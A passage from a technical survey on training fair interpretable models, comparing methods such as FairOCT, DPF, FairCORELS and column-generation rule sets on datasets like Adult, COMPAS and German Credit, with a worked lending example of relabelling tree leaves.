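Kamiran and colleagues found that changing the split criterion alone did not significantly reduce discrimination, which they called a surprising failure. *FairUDT* (Zahid, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which Kamiran co-wrote, explains that neither the difference nor the ratio of the two gains worked well. The sum worked better, but only when the researchers then changed the predictions in some of the leaves. This makes sense because the sum favours leaves dominated by one group, and changing the prediction in such a leaf moves that group's approval rate much more than the other's.

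In the 2013 results for the greedy approach on Adult, an ordinary tree had 86.0% accuracy and a demographic parity disparity of 0.167, even though it did not use sex to predict. A tree trained with the modified criterion, on data that the researchers had first corrected for discrimination, had 84.4% accuracy and a disparity of 0.033. The loss of 1.6 percentage points in accuracy is the combined effect of both changes. The results do not include the size of either tree, so they provide little evidence about the loss for small trees.

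Later versions let the user decide how much the sensitive attribute counts. In *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*, Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) presented GroupCART, which favours splits that make the label easier to guess and the sensitive attribute harder to guess. They trained 20 trees on Adult with different weights on the two aims, using race as the sensitive attribute. Five of these trees could be beaten on fairness only by a tree with worse predictive performance, and vice versa. GroupCART averages the predictions of such trees, and Peng and colleagues report a negligible change in performance. But checking a prediction then means following several trees, so this result does not show how much performance a single small tree would lose.

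### Relabelling leaves

The more successful part of the 2010 method keeps the tree's splits and changes the predictions in some leaves. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, and a tree with four leaves. The last two columns show the effect of reversing the prediction in one leaf.

| Leaf | Group A | Group B | Would repay | Prediction | Accuracy lost (points) | Change in A's approval rate minus B's |
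|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 60 | 80% | approve | 18.0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 55% | approve | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 45% | refuse | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 120 | 160 | 10% | refuse | 22.4 | −0.20 |

The tree classifies 723 people correctly, an accuracy of 72.3%. It approves 60% of group A and 35% of group B, so the disparity is 0.25. The accuracy lost in each leaf is the leaf's share of applicants times |2η − 1| from the previous section, where η is the leaf's repayment rate.

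Refusing everyone in leaf 2 lowers accuracy by 2 points, the smallest loss of the three changes, but leaves the disparity at 0.25 because the leaf holds 20% of each group. Approving everyone in leaf 3 lowers accuracy by 2.2 points and reduces the disparity to 0.20. To reach parity, the lender has to refuse everyone in leaf 1, which lowers accuracy by 18 points to 54.3%. Refusing all 1,000 applicants would give an accuracy of 52.3%.

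The four leaves allow 16 combinations of predictions, but none offers a useful compromise between these options. A few have a disparity of 0.05, but they are all less accurate than the combination that reaches parity. The lender therefore loses 18 points of accuracy whether the tolerance is 0.19 or zero.

Choosing which leaves to relabel is a version of the knapsack problem. The lender needs a set of leaves that together remove enough of the disparity at the lowest total loss of accuracy. *Fairness-Aware Process Mining* (2019) describes the greedy solution of Kamiran and colleagues, which ranks the leaves by disparity removed per point of accuracy lost and relabels them in that order until the disparity is within the tolerance.

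Greedy relabelling can choose a poor set of leaves in a small tree. In the example, leaf 3 has the best ratio and leaf 1 the next best. With a tolerance of 0.10, the method relabels leaf 3 first, which leaves the disparity at 0.20, so it then relabels leaf 1, which changes the disparity to 0.05 in favour of group B. The final accuracy is 52.1%, slightly lower than that of refusing everyone. Relabelling leaf 1 alone would have given 54.3% accuracy and exact parity.

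A user with a small tree can avoid this mistake by trying every combination of leaves, since eight leaves have only 256 combinations. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) addresses a similar problem outside fairness, in which the user chooses which leaves of a fixed tree should pass their cases to a more complex model, within a limit on the share of cases passed. This is also a knapsack problem over leaves, and standard solvers can usually solve it exactly because trees have few leaves.

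An organisation may also have to limit the direction of the changes. If the lender may only turn refusals into approvals, it can get below 0.10 with the smallest loss of accuracy by approving leaf 4, which lowers accuracy by 22.4 points.

### Why the splits have to change too

Even the best relabelling is limited to the tree's existing leaves. Suppose another feature splits leaf 4 into two parts. The smaller part has 12 people from group A and 48 from group B, and 40% of these 60 people would repay. The larger part has the remaining 220 people, of whom only four would repay. Approving the smaller part lowers accuracy by 1.2 points and reduces the disparity by 0.10. Approving both the smaller part and leaf 3 lowers accuracy by 3.4 points and reduces the disparity from 0.25 to 0.10.

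The new tree does not have to be larger. Once the lender approves leaf 3, leaves 2 and 3 have the same prediction. If they come from the same split, the lender can remove that split and divide leaf 4 instead. The resulting four-leaf tree has 68.9% accuracy at a disparity of 0.10, while relabelling the original leaves gives 54.3%. Most of the apparent 18-point accuracy loss from the fairness constraint came from keeping the old splits.

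A learner that optimizes only accuracy would never make the new split, because refusal is the most accurate prediction on both sides. The split is useful only under a fairness constraint and alongside changes elsewhere in the tree. The training method therefore has to choose splits and predictions together.

Zahid and colleagues avoid the coarse steps differently, by changing the labels of only some people in a leaf. They choose splits that expose the largest differences in outcomes between the favoured and the disadvantaged group, then relabel people in the leaves where the difference exceeds a threshold. They report good results on COMPAS and German Credit, but they use the method to prepare training data for other classifiers. As Kamiran and colleagues point out about such methods in general, limiting the disparity in the training data does not guarantee a limit on the disparity of the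 model trained on it.

### Exact search with a fairness penalty

Exact methods treat the whole tree as one optimisation problem. Most use mixed-integer optimisation, which describes a tree by linear equations and inequalities and requires many of the variables to be 0 or 1. For example, one variable might be 1 if the top question is about age, and another if a certain applicant reaches a certain leaf. The solver searches for good trees and also calculates an upper limit on the accuracy of any tree by letting these variables take fractional values. When the best tree found reaches this limit, it is proved optimal. If the solver runs out of time first, it returns the best tree so far without proving it optimal.

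Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, used this approach to minimise the error rate plus a weighted index of discrimination. One of their indices measures unequal outcomes across groups. It sums, over every label and group, the absolute difference between the group's rate and the overall rate. With two groups and two labels, this index is twice the demographic parity disparity, so a penalty weight from this work has to be doubled if it is applied to the disparity itself.

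Their second index compares people who are alike in everything except the sensitive attribute. For each person, it measures whether predictions for the most similar people differ by group. All the experiments in the paper use this index, so the reported accuracy losses do not result from enforcing demographic parity, even though later papers often cite the method as a way to train trees that satisfy it.

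Aghaei and colleagues raised the penalty weight in steps of 0.1 until the index on the training data fell below 0.01%, and then tested the tree on unseen data. On Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, their trees were slightly more accurate than the greedy trees of 2010 at the lowest discrimination levels, and more accurate than logistic regression with a fairness penalty. Solving took an average of 4.4 to 5.1 hours, depending on the dataset, with a limit of 5 hours, so the solver must have stopped many runs before proving the tree optimal. The greedy method took 5 to 66 seconds.

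### FairOCT and its linear constraints

The mixed-integer method of Jo and colleagues, called FairOCT, replaces the penalty with a hard limit and describes the tree more efficiently. It treats each person in the training data as one unit of flow that enters at the top of the tree and ends in one of two sinks, "predicted positive" or "predicted negative". Four sets of rules turn the flow into a tree:

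1. Each node tests one feature, makes a prediction, or drops out because a node above it already makes one.
2. Whatever flows into a node flows out again, to the left, to the right or into a sink.
3. A person can go left only if the tested feature is 0 for them, and right only if it is 1.
4. A person can enter a sink only from a node that predicts that sink's label.

The solver maximises the number of people who end up in the sink that matches their true label. Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ ends up in the positive sink and 0 otherwise, and let $N_A$ and $N_B$ be the sizes of the groups. Demographic parity within a tolerance δ is then

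$$-\delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i \in A} z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{i \in B} z_i \;\le\; \delta.$$

These are two linear inequalities, so the user can add them without changing anything else. For equal opportunity, the sums and group sizes include only people whose true label is positive. Equalized odds adds the same pair of inequalities for people whose true label is negative. With more than two groups, each pair gets its own inequalities. Jo and colleagues also show how to require parity only among people with the same value of some legitimate feature, such as the number of prior crimes. Alternatively, the constraints can require that a minority group do better by a set margin.

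All these measures are linear because their denominators are fixed before training. A rule that the share of approved people who repay must be equal across groups is not linear, because its denominator, the number of people approved in each group, depends on the tree.

As printed, the formulation allows at most one unit of flow per person, which is enough when only accuracy matters. Under a fairness constraint, however, the solver could send no flow for someone whom the tree wrongly approves. This would not reduce the number of correct predictions, but it would lower the group's recorded approval rate and make the tree look fairer than it is. Implementers can prevent this by requiring exactly one unit per person.

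### The FairOCT experiments

Jo and colleagues tested FairOCT in 2023 on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit. They split each dataset at random five times, with 75% for training and 25% for testing, and trained trees with one, two and three levels of questions. They varied the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.55 in steps of 0.01, which makes 825 runs for each dataset and fairness measure. They used demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal false positive rates on all three datasets, and on COMPAS also demographic parity among people with the same number of prior crimes. Each run had a three-hour limit. The solver could not handle the full Adult training set, so they trained on 2,700 people and used the same test set as for the other methods.

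On COMPAS, the trees had accuracies between 55% and 68% and disparities between 0 and 0.25 on the test data. On Adult, accuracy varied by at most 5 points and disparity by at most 0.10. Trees of all three depths did about equally well, but this does not mean that deeper trees are no better. Jo and colleagues attribute it mainly to the trees with three levels, for which the solver rarely finished in time:

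| Average training time in seconds | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy splits and relabelling, depth 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| FairOCT, depth 1 | 145 | 93 | 27 |
| FairOCT, depth 2 | 3,015 | 8,371 | 6,645 |
| FairOCT, depth 3 | 10,798 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| 2019 penalty method, depth 1 | 2,211 | 9,516 | 612 |
| 2019 penalty method, depth 2 or 3 | 10,800 | 10,800 | 10,800 |

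The solver's time limit was 10,800 seconds. Unfinished runs make it hard to measure the accuracy lost to the fairness constraint, because this loss is the difference in accuracy between the best tree without the constraint and the best tree with it. If the solver stops further from the optimum with the constraint than without it, the measured loss is too high, and in the opposite case it is too low. The results for depths 1 and 2 are more reliable, although some runs at depth 2 probably reached the limit too.

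FairOCT's trees were consistently more accurate than the greedy ones under the same conditions. Jo and colleagues put the average gain on unseen data at 1.6 points over ordinary splits, 1.7 over IGC − IGS and 2.8 over IGC + IGS, with relabelling used in all three. Kamiran and colleagues had recommended IGC + IGS with relabelling. It may do worst here because a tree with at most eight leaves has little room for splits that separate the groups but barely help predict the label. FairOCT kept its advantage on Adult, where it learned from only 2,700 people.

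Jo and colleagues ran the 2019 penalty method with demographic parity and found it about as accurate as FairOCT but at least ten times slower. Like any penalty, it also gave less control over the disparity.

### The gap of 4.2 points to complex models

The same experiments measured the price of interpretability mentioned in the first section. Jo and colleagues compared the small trees with large decision trees, logistic regression, nearest-neighbour models, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. They made the other models fairer in three ways: removing the correlation between the features and the sensitive attribute, training with a range of fairness weights, and adjusting the decision thresholds after training. At the same disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 points more accurate on unseen data than FairOCT.

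This average covers only the disparities that both kinds of model reached. On COMPAS, a neural network trained on decorrelated data was about 3 points more accurate than a two-level FairOCT tree, but the network had no results below a disparity of 0.15. On German Credit, a random forest was about 6 points more accurate than a two-level FairOCT tree. The complex models rarely got below 0.05, so a lender that needs a disparity of 0.02 cannot use the 4.2-point average to estimate how much accuracy it would lose by using a small tree.

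The missing results come from the fairness methods and may not reflect a limit of complex models. A random forest can reach parity if its user sets a separate threshold for each group, as the previous section explained. The threshold method in this experiment was meant to do something similar, but it produced disparities of about 0.6 to 0.9. Ordinary models have far smaller disparities on such data, which suggests that the method was not applied properly.

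Other features of the experiment probably exaggerate the gap. The solver did not finish most of the three-level trees, and on Adult the small trees were trained on data from 2,700 people, while the complex models had the full training set. Choosing the best of many complex models by accuracy on the test data also favours them, because the highest score is partly due to luck. The 4.2 points are best read as the gap between the complex models and the small trees that FairOCT could find in three hours.

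### Why a fairness limit complicates the search

Faster exact methods use dynamic programming, which builds the best tree out of the best subtrees. For each possible first question, the search finds the best subtree for the people who answer yes and the best one for those who answer no, then adds the two subtrees' errors. It chooses the question with the lowest total. Neither subtree affects the other, so the search can solve each one once, store the result and reuse it whenever the same set of people comes up again.

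A limit on the disparity of the whole tree breaks this independence, because one subtree can offset the unfairness of the other. In the lender's tree, suppose that leaves 1 and 2 form the left subtree and leaves 3 and 4 form the right. A subtree's imbalance is the share of all group A applicants it approves minus the share of all group B applicants it approves. The imbalance of the whole tree is the sum of the two subtrees' imbalances.

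| Side | Leaves approved | Errors | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 and 2 | 150 | +0.25 |
| Left | 2 only | 330 | 0 |
| Right | None | 127 | 0 |
| Right | 3 only | 149 | −0.05 |
| Right | 4 only | 351 | −0.20 |
| Right | 3 and 4 | 373 | −0.25 |

The left side has two other options, which make more errors for the same imbalance. On the right side alone, refusing everyone gives the fewest errors and no imbalance. But approving leaf 3 makes the whole tree fairer, even though it makes the right side less balanced. A search that kept only the option of refusing everyone on the right would therefore miss the tree that approves leaves 1, 2 and 3, which makes 299 errors and has a disparity of 0.20.

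The search therefore has to keep many versions of each subtree, and their number grows quickly with the number of features and the depth. In 2022 van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees*, showed how to discard most of them safely. Their algorithm, DPF, keeps track of the lowest and highest imbalance that the rest of the tree could still have, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. A subtree with imbalance $I$ then leads to a final imbalance between

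$$R_{\min} + I \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\max} + I.$$

The best possible disparity is zero if this range includes zero, and otherwise the absolute value of the end closer to zero. The worst possible disparity is the absolute value of the end further from zero. DPF discards a version of a subtree in either of two cases:

- Its best possible disparity is above the tolerance.
- Another version makes no more errors and either has the same imbalance or has a worst possible disparity no higher than this one's best.

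Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and the left side of the lender's tree must have an imbalance between 0.20 and 0.25. The final disparity is then at least 0.20 if the right side refuses everyone, and at least 0.15 if it approves only leaf 3. Both exceed the tolerance, so DPF can drop these two versions of the right side without examining the left side further. It keeps the two versions that approve leaf 4 because they can still end up within the tolerance.

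The bounds start wide and tighten during the search. The left side contains 360 of the 600 people in group A and 140 of the 400 in group B. Before the search reaches that side, the imbalance there could be anywhere from −0.35, if the tree approves everyone there from group B and no one from group A, to +0.60, if it does the reverse. Once the search has solved the left side with the splits in the example, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.25. The search then uses this narrower range to discard versions of the right side.

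### Runtimes of DPF and FairOCT

van der Linden and colleagues ran DPF and FairOCT on 12 datasets with a demographic parity tolerance of 0.01 and a limit of one hour. Both methods received the whole dataset. The datasets included these four:

| Dataset | People | Yes-or-no features | FairOCT, depth 2 | DPF, depth 2 | DPF, depth 3 | DPF, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 9 | over 1 hour | under 1 s | under 1 s | 9 s |
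| German Credit | 1,000 | 69 | over 1 hour | under 1 s | 2 s | 12 min |
| Adult | 45,222 | 17 | over 1 hour | under 1 s | under 1 s | 17 min |
| KDD census income | 284,556 | 117 | out of memory | under 1 s | 32 s | over 1 hour |

DPF found the best three-level tree in under a minute on every dataset, and the best four-level tree within an hour on eight of the 12. Without the rules for discarding subtrees, it found the best four-level tree within an hour on only four datasets. On COMPAS, the rules cut the time from more than an hour to 9 seconds.

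FairOCT and DPF slow down for different reasons. FairOCT needs separate variables for every person in the data, so Jo and colleagues had to shrink Adult to 2,700 people. DPF's runtime depends mainly on how many different subtrees it has to combine, which rises exponentially with the number of features. After a certain point, adding more people hardly increases the runtime. With DPF, a user with a large dataset can therefore keep all the records but may have to choose the features carefully, or group a numerical feature such as age into a few bands. Requiring a minimum number of people in each leaf also shortens the search, often with little effect on accuracy.

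Measuring how much accuracy is lost to a fairness constraint requires trees at many tolerances, so training speed matters. DPF can find the whole trade-off curve in one search. For COMPAS trees with two levels, it found a curve of 29 trees in 0.12 seconds. FairOCT has to solve a separate problem for each tolerance, and each can take an hour or more.

*Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) returns to the greedy IGC − IGS criterion as its starting point because, it argues, exact fair trees are still quite shallow, which severely limits their accuracy. This objection concerns a mixed-integer method. It is weaker against DPF, whose four-level trees can have up to 16 leaves, and few people would call a much larger tree easy to read. The objection still holds for datasets with many features, where even DPF cannot finish at depth 4, and for users who care more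 about accuracy than about size.

Unlike FairOCT, the published version of DPF handles only two groups and demographic parity, although van der Linden and colleagues expect that extending it to measures such as equal opportunity would be easy. For the four racial groups in COMPAS, or for equalized odds, FairOCT is slower but works without modification, preferably with only two levels of questions so that the solver is more likely to finish. If neither method can handle the data, a user can grow several greedy trees with different fairness weights and try every relabelling of each. The accuracy of the best resulting tree within the fairness tolerance is a lower bound on the highest training accuracy that a fair tree of that size can achieve.

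## Training rule lists, rule sets and scoring systems under a fairness constraint

As with trees, an algorithm searching for a fair rule list cannot evaluate rules one at a time, because each rule's effect on fairness depends on the other rules. It also has far more candidates to consider, because almost any combination of conditions can form a rule.

### How FairCORELS works

In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues published FairCORELS, which adds a fairness limit to CORELS, the exact search for rule lists by Angelino and colleagues. It works as follows:

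1. Mine candidate rules. The program turns the features into yes-or-no conditions and keeps single conditions, their opposites and pairs. A pair has to apply to at least 10% of people on Adult or 1% on COMPAS. This gives 144 candidates on Adult and 166 on COMPAS.
2. Arrange the possible lists in a tree of prefixes. A prefix is the opening part of a list, and each branch adds one more rule to it.
3. Score each list by its error plus 0.001 per rule.
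4. Prune the tree. Once a rule applies to someone, later rules cannot change that person's prediction, so the prefix's mistakes stay in every longer list. These mistakes plus the charge for length are a lower bound on the score. If the bound is no better than the best score so far, the program discards the prefix and everything below it. This is called branch and bound.
5. Accept a list as the new best only if it has a better score and its disparity is within the limit.
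6. Repeat the search for 60 limits between 0 and 1. For each limit, train on four fifths of the data, test on the rest, and average over the five possible splits. Keep the results that no other result beats on both error and disparity.

Most of the 60 limits probably had no effect. The unconstrained list on Adult has a demographic parity disparity of 0.091, so any limit above that changes nothing. If the limits were evenly spaced, only six were below it. Repeating the experiment with most of the limits below the unconstrained model's disparity would be more informative.

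### Why the fairness limit makes pruning harder

A prefix's mistakes can only increase as the list gets longer, but its disparity can rise or fall. Suppose each group has 500 defendants and a prefix flags 100 people in group A and 20 in group B as likely to reoffend. The disparity so far is 0.16, but later rules can flag more people in group B, so the program has to keep the prefix even if the tolerance is 0.05. It could discard a prefix that flags 450 people in group A and clears 400 in group B, because the final disparity would be at least 0.70, but short prefixes are rarely that extreme.

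The limit also makes the bound on the score less effective at ruling out prefixes. On Adult, the unconstrained list scores about 17.6% (17.1% error plus 0.5% for five rules), while the list with a parity limit scores 20.3%. A search without the limit can therefore discard a prefix whose bound is 19%, but a search with the limit has to explore it. The search also can't rely on every rule in the best list improving accuracy, since a rule may be there only to reduce the disparity.

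The 2019 program had no bounds on disparity, which Aïvodji and colleagues left for future work. It stopped once it had stored four million prefixes. With 144 candidates, there are 2.9 million ways to choose the first three rules, so the search could easily stop before proving a list optimal. According to *Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues, 2021, since revised), a 2022 follow-up by the FairCORELS team produces certifiably optimal fair rule lists.

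### The published rule lists side by side

These are two of the lists for Adult, which predict whether a person's income is high or low:

| Rule | No fairness limit | Demographic parity limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital gain of 5,119 or more: high | Capital gain of 5,119 or more: high |
| 2 | Single: low | Not in a professional occupation: low |
| 3 | Private sector and bachelor's degree: high | Private sector and over 50 hours a week: low |
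| 4 | Master's degree or doctorate: high | Aged 36 to 61: high |
| 5 | Capital loss of 1,882 to 1,978: high | Anyone else: low |
| 6 | Anyone else: low | |
| Accuracy | 82.9% | 80.1% |
| Disparity | 0.091 | 0.019 |

Only the rule on capital gains is in both lists. The constrained list no longer uses marital status or education. Its third rule strangely predicts a low income for professionals who work long hours in the private sector. Many of them are probably well-paid men, in which case the rule makes the list less accurate and is there to lower the rate of positive predictions for men.

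The change on COMPAS is larger:

| Rule | No fairness limit | Equalized odds limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than three priors: reoffend | No juvenile misdemeanours and one prior: no |
| 2 | Male and aged 21 to 22: reoffend | No juvenile crimes and aged 26 to 45: no |
| 3 | Aged 18 to 20: reoffend | No juvenile crimes and no priors: no |
| 4 | Aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors: reoffend | Anyone else: reoffend |
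| 5 | Anyone else: no | |
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 59.1% |
| Disparity | 0.217 | 0.048 |

The constrained list now predicts by default that a person will reoffend. Among people with no juvenile record, it predicts that a 30-year-old with ten prior offences will not reoffend and that a 60-year-old with two will. One advantage of a readable model is that a court could see this in a few seconds and would probably refuse to use the list.

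The paper's definition of equalized odds adds the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, but the table's figure of 0.217 for the unconstrained list is the average of the two gaps, which are 0.212 for true positives and 0.222 for false positives. The sum falls from 0.434 to about 0.096, assuming that the table's figure for the constrained list is also an average.

On COMPAS, limits on demographic parity and equal opportunity lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Accuracy was 58.1% with a demographic parity disparity of 0.040, and 58.5% with an equal opportunity disparity of 0.072. It was higher when the constraint compared how often each group's predictions were correct, at 64.2% for positive predictions alone and 64.5% for positive and negative predictions together.

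### Training or test figures

The FairCORELS trade-off curves show averages on test data, but Aïvodji and colleagues do not say which data they used to score the example lists. On Adult, the list with an equal opportunity limit has the same rules as the unconstrained list, in a different order that changes no predictions. Its accuracy is 82.3%, while the unconstrained list's is 82.9%, so the two scores must come from different samples.

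If the samples come from the five splits, they are probably test sets. Each test set has about 6,060 people, so a difference of 0.6 points between two of them is normal. Two training sets share three quarters of their records, so they would differ by 0.6 points only if the corresponding test sets differed by 2.4 points, which is unlikely. The COMPAS results also suggest this. The list with 64.5% accuracy is 3.6 points less accurate than the unconstrained list, but the two differ only in their predictions for women aged 18 to 20 with at most three priors, a group that is probably too small to explain the difference.

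Subtracting the published accuracies gives a cost of 0.6 points for equal opportunity on Adult, but the actual cost is zero because the two lists make identical predictions. If each list was scored on a different test set, chance alone could move the 2.8-point cost on Adult by about 1.4 points in either direction and the 9-point cost on COMPAS by about 4. These last two costs are probably real, but the exact figures are not reliable.

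### Rule sets built by column generation

Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, train rule sets without fixing the candidate rules in advance. Their version of Adult has 249 yes-or-no features, which allow 2²⁴⁹ − 1 possible rules, far too many to list. Column generation creates only rules that are likely to help:

1. Start with some rules taken from a random forest.
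2. Find the best combination of these rules, allowing fractions of a rule. This relaxed problem is quick to solve. Its solution also gives each person with a positive label a value μ, which is roughly the loss that the model would avoid by covering that person.
3. Look for a new rule that would reduce the loss. Without a fairness limit, a rule is worth adding if the following sum is negative, where λ is the charge for length:

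$$\text{negatives covered} \;-\; \sum_{\text{positives covered}} \mu_i \;+\; \lambda\,(1 + \text{number of conditions}).$$

4. Add the rule and return to step 2. Stop when no such rule exists or when time runs out.
5. Choose the best set of whole rules from all those created, within limits on total size and disparity.

For example, suppose a rule with three conditions covers 40 reoffenders, each with a value of 0.9, and 25 people who did not reoffend. If λ is 2, the sum is 25 − 36 + 8 = −3, so the program adds the rule.

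A fairness constraint changes which rules are worth adding. Under equalized odds, a false positive counts as more than one error in the group with the higher false positive rate and less than one in the other group. The search therefore creates rules that an accuracy-only search would not.

The program enforces the limit on equal opportunity exactly but only approximates the limit on false positives. To keep the problem small, it counts a wrongly flagged person once for every rule that applies to them. Suppose each group has 100 people who did not reoffend. In group A, one rule applies to each of them. In group B, two rules apply to each of 50 people and none to the rest. Both groups have a count of 100, but their false positive rates are 100% and 50%. Lawless and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, but in their experiments no rule set exceeded the limit on the training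 data.

### Results on Adult, COMPAS and Default

Lawless and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and Default, which covers 30,000 credit card customers. The table gives average test results without a fairness limit, and size as the equal opportunity limit tightens from 0.5 to 0.01. Disparity under equalized odds is the larger of the two gaps. Size is the number of rules plus the number of conditions.

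| Dataset | Accuracy | Equal opportunity disparity | Equalized odds disparity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.5% | 0.076 | 0.076 | 50.5 to 59.9 |
| COMPAS | 67.6% | 0.238 | 0.241 | 9.2 to 11.2 |
| Default | 82.0% | 0.013 | 0.019 | 9.3 to 11.4 |

The trade-off curves compare the rule sets with two kinds of fair logistic regression and a randomised combination of decision trees. On COMPAS and Default, no other method was more accurate at any level of disparity. On Adult, one of the logistic regressions was more accurate when the disparity limit was loose, with 85.2% accuracy and an equal opportunity disparity of 0.119. Below a disparity of 0.025, the rule sets were the most accurate on all three datasets.

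On Default, the unconstrained rule sets already have an average disparity below 0.025, so a limit at that level should reduce accuracy very little. In a separate experiment on Adult using only rules from random forests, Lawless and colleagues got 82.8% test accuracy without a limit and 81.7% with an equal opportunity limit of 0.025, a loss of 1.1 points. The same experiment gave 77.7% on Default with the limit. The 4.3-point difference between this and the 82.0% in the table does not measure the effect of the limit alone, because the 82.0% comes from rule sets built with column generation. Always predicting the majority class gives 77.9% accuracy on Default, so the random forest rules were of little use there.

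The rule sets also became larger under tight fairness limits. A rule set of size 60 on Adult might have 15 rules with three conditions each, which is not easy to check. Someone who needs a fixed size would need to compare the constrained and unconstrained models at that size, where the loss of accuracy may be greater.

### A rule set that uses race

For COMPAS, Lawless and colleagues also give the results of two rule sets trained on one split of the data. The unconstrained one has 67.2% test accuracy, with gaps of 0.20 in false negative rates and 0.22 in false positive rates. With an equalized odds limit of 0.05, accuracy is 65.1% and the gaps are 0.01 and 0.034. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, prints the constrained rule set. It predicts reoffending for anyone under 45 whom the COMPAS tool rates as high risk and who is either

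- not Black, or
- Black, male and charged with a misdemeanour.

The rule set loses 2.1 points of accuracy, far less than the 9 points FairCORELS loses, even though the rule set's remaining gaps between groups are also smaller. The main reason may be that the rule set uses race and FairCORELS does not. As the lender example showed, a group-blind model can lose much more accuracy under the same limit. The rule set also uses the COMPAS tool's rating as a feature. An organisation that is not allowed to treat people differently by race could not use this rule set, and could not use the 2.1 points to estimate how much accuracy it would lose under a fairness constraint.

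Small changes in the training data can produce very different rules, so some of the differences between the rules of a constrained and an unconstrained model may not be caused by the fairness constraint. Lawless and colleagues trained two unconstrained rule sets on different splits of COMPAS, and the two sets had almost the same accuracy but no rules in common.

### Why two teams got different results for FairCORELS

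Lawless and colleagues also ran the public FairCORELS code without a fairness limit. Its accuracy was well below the figures that Aïvodji and colleagues had published, and several settings differed:

| | Aïvodji and colleagues | Rerun by Lawless and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Adult | 82.9% | 77.7% |
| Accuracy on COMPAS | 68.1% | 60.8% |
| Cut-offs for numerical features on Adult | Chosen to predict the label | Deciles |
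| Conditions per rule | Up to 2 | Up to 2 on Adult, 5 on COMPAS |
| Charge per rule | 0.001 | Values from 0.0001 to 10 |
| Search order | Four compared | Default |
| Memory | 32 GB | 16 GB |

Lawless and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how they prepared the data, the computers they used, or a difference between the public code and the code that produced the published results. They do not choose among these explanations.

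The number of candidate rules could explain much of the gap. On Adult, 249 features give about 31,000 single conditions and pairs before any filtering, compared with 144 candidate rules in the original experiment. That allows nearly a billion choices for the first two rules alone. On COMPAS, 24 features and up to five conditions per rule give about 55,000 combinations, compared with 166 in the original. A search that runs out of memory early in such a large space may return a poor list. The rerun's other results fit this explanation. On Default, FairCORELS had the same accuracy as the majority rule and no disparity. On COMPAS, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across the test sets, compared with 1.1 for the rule sets of Lawless and colleagues.

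A weak search can badly distort the measured accuracy cost. If an analyst took the rerun's 77.7% as the unconstrained accuracy on Adult, the fairness constraint would appear to improve accuracy by 2.4 points, because the constrained list reached 80.1%. On COMPAS, the same mistake would shrink the apparent cost from 9 points to 1.7. The constrained and unconstrained accuracies should therefore come from the same experiment, with the same candidate rules and enough time for each search.

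The same problem affects comparisons between methods. When researchers rerun a competing method and get worse results than its developers did, the rerun shows only what the method achieved with those settings. Lawless and colleagues moved their FairCORELS results to an appendix and explained the discrepancy. Even in this rerun, FairCORELS was more accurate than the logistic regressions and the randomised trees at low disparities, though less accurate than the new rule sets.

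### Scoring systems and credit scorecards

Lumadjeng and colleagues classify each person by a weighted vote of the rules that apply to them, which makes the model similar to a scoring system. They use linear programming without whole-number variables because programs that need one such variable for every person become too slow on large datasets. They generate new rules by training ordinary decision trees on weighted data, and the user can add fairness constraints.

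A scoring system with small whole-number points can use the same linear fairness constraints as FairOCT, applied to whether each person's total reaches the cut-off. But everyone with the same total gets the same prediction, which limits the choice of cut-offs. The three-item recidivism score described earlier has four possible totals, so only three cut-offs give some people a different prediction from others. If none of them meets the fairness tolerance, the lender or court has to change the items or the points, or look for a fairer scoring system that is nearly as accurate.

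Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, add a fairness limit to a credit scorecard. The scorecard is a logistic regression on features divided into ranges, and the user can require, for example, that more missed payments never lower the estimated risk. They measure disparity by how differently the two groups are spread across bands of the final score. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of groups A and B in band $k$, the constraint is

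$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The sum is zero when both groups have the same distribution of scores, but its size is hard to translate into a gap in approval rates. With two bands, approving 67% of group A and 33% of group B gives a value of 0.48, which is within a limit of 0.5, the strictest in the range that Sudjianto and Burakov expect most lenders to use. A lender who cares about demographic parity should therefore check the approval rates directly.

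They tested nine limits from 0.1 to 3 on 20,000 synthetic loan records. The first improvements in fairness reduced predictive power only a little, while very strict limits reduced it a lot. They measured predictive power by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so the results do not show how much accuracy was lost. Their curve may also not show the best possible scorecards, because their program maximises a convex function. They say that convexity ensures a globally optimal solution, but that argument applies to minimising such a function, not maximising it.

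### Groups defined by several attributes

The fair COMPAS rule set above never predicts reoffending for a Black woman, so it misses every Black woman who does reoffend. The constraint did not prevent this because it compared defendants only by race. Lawless and colleagues propose treating Black men, Black women, white men and white women as four groups and limiting the gap between each pair.

This becomes impractical with many attributes. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, use a census dataset with 12 protected attributes, which can be combined into about 56 million subgroups. They limit the false positive gap for each subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's size:

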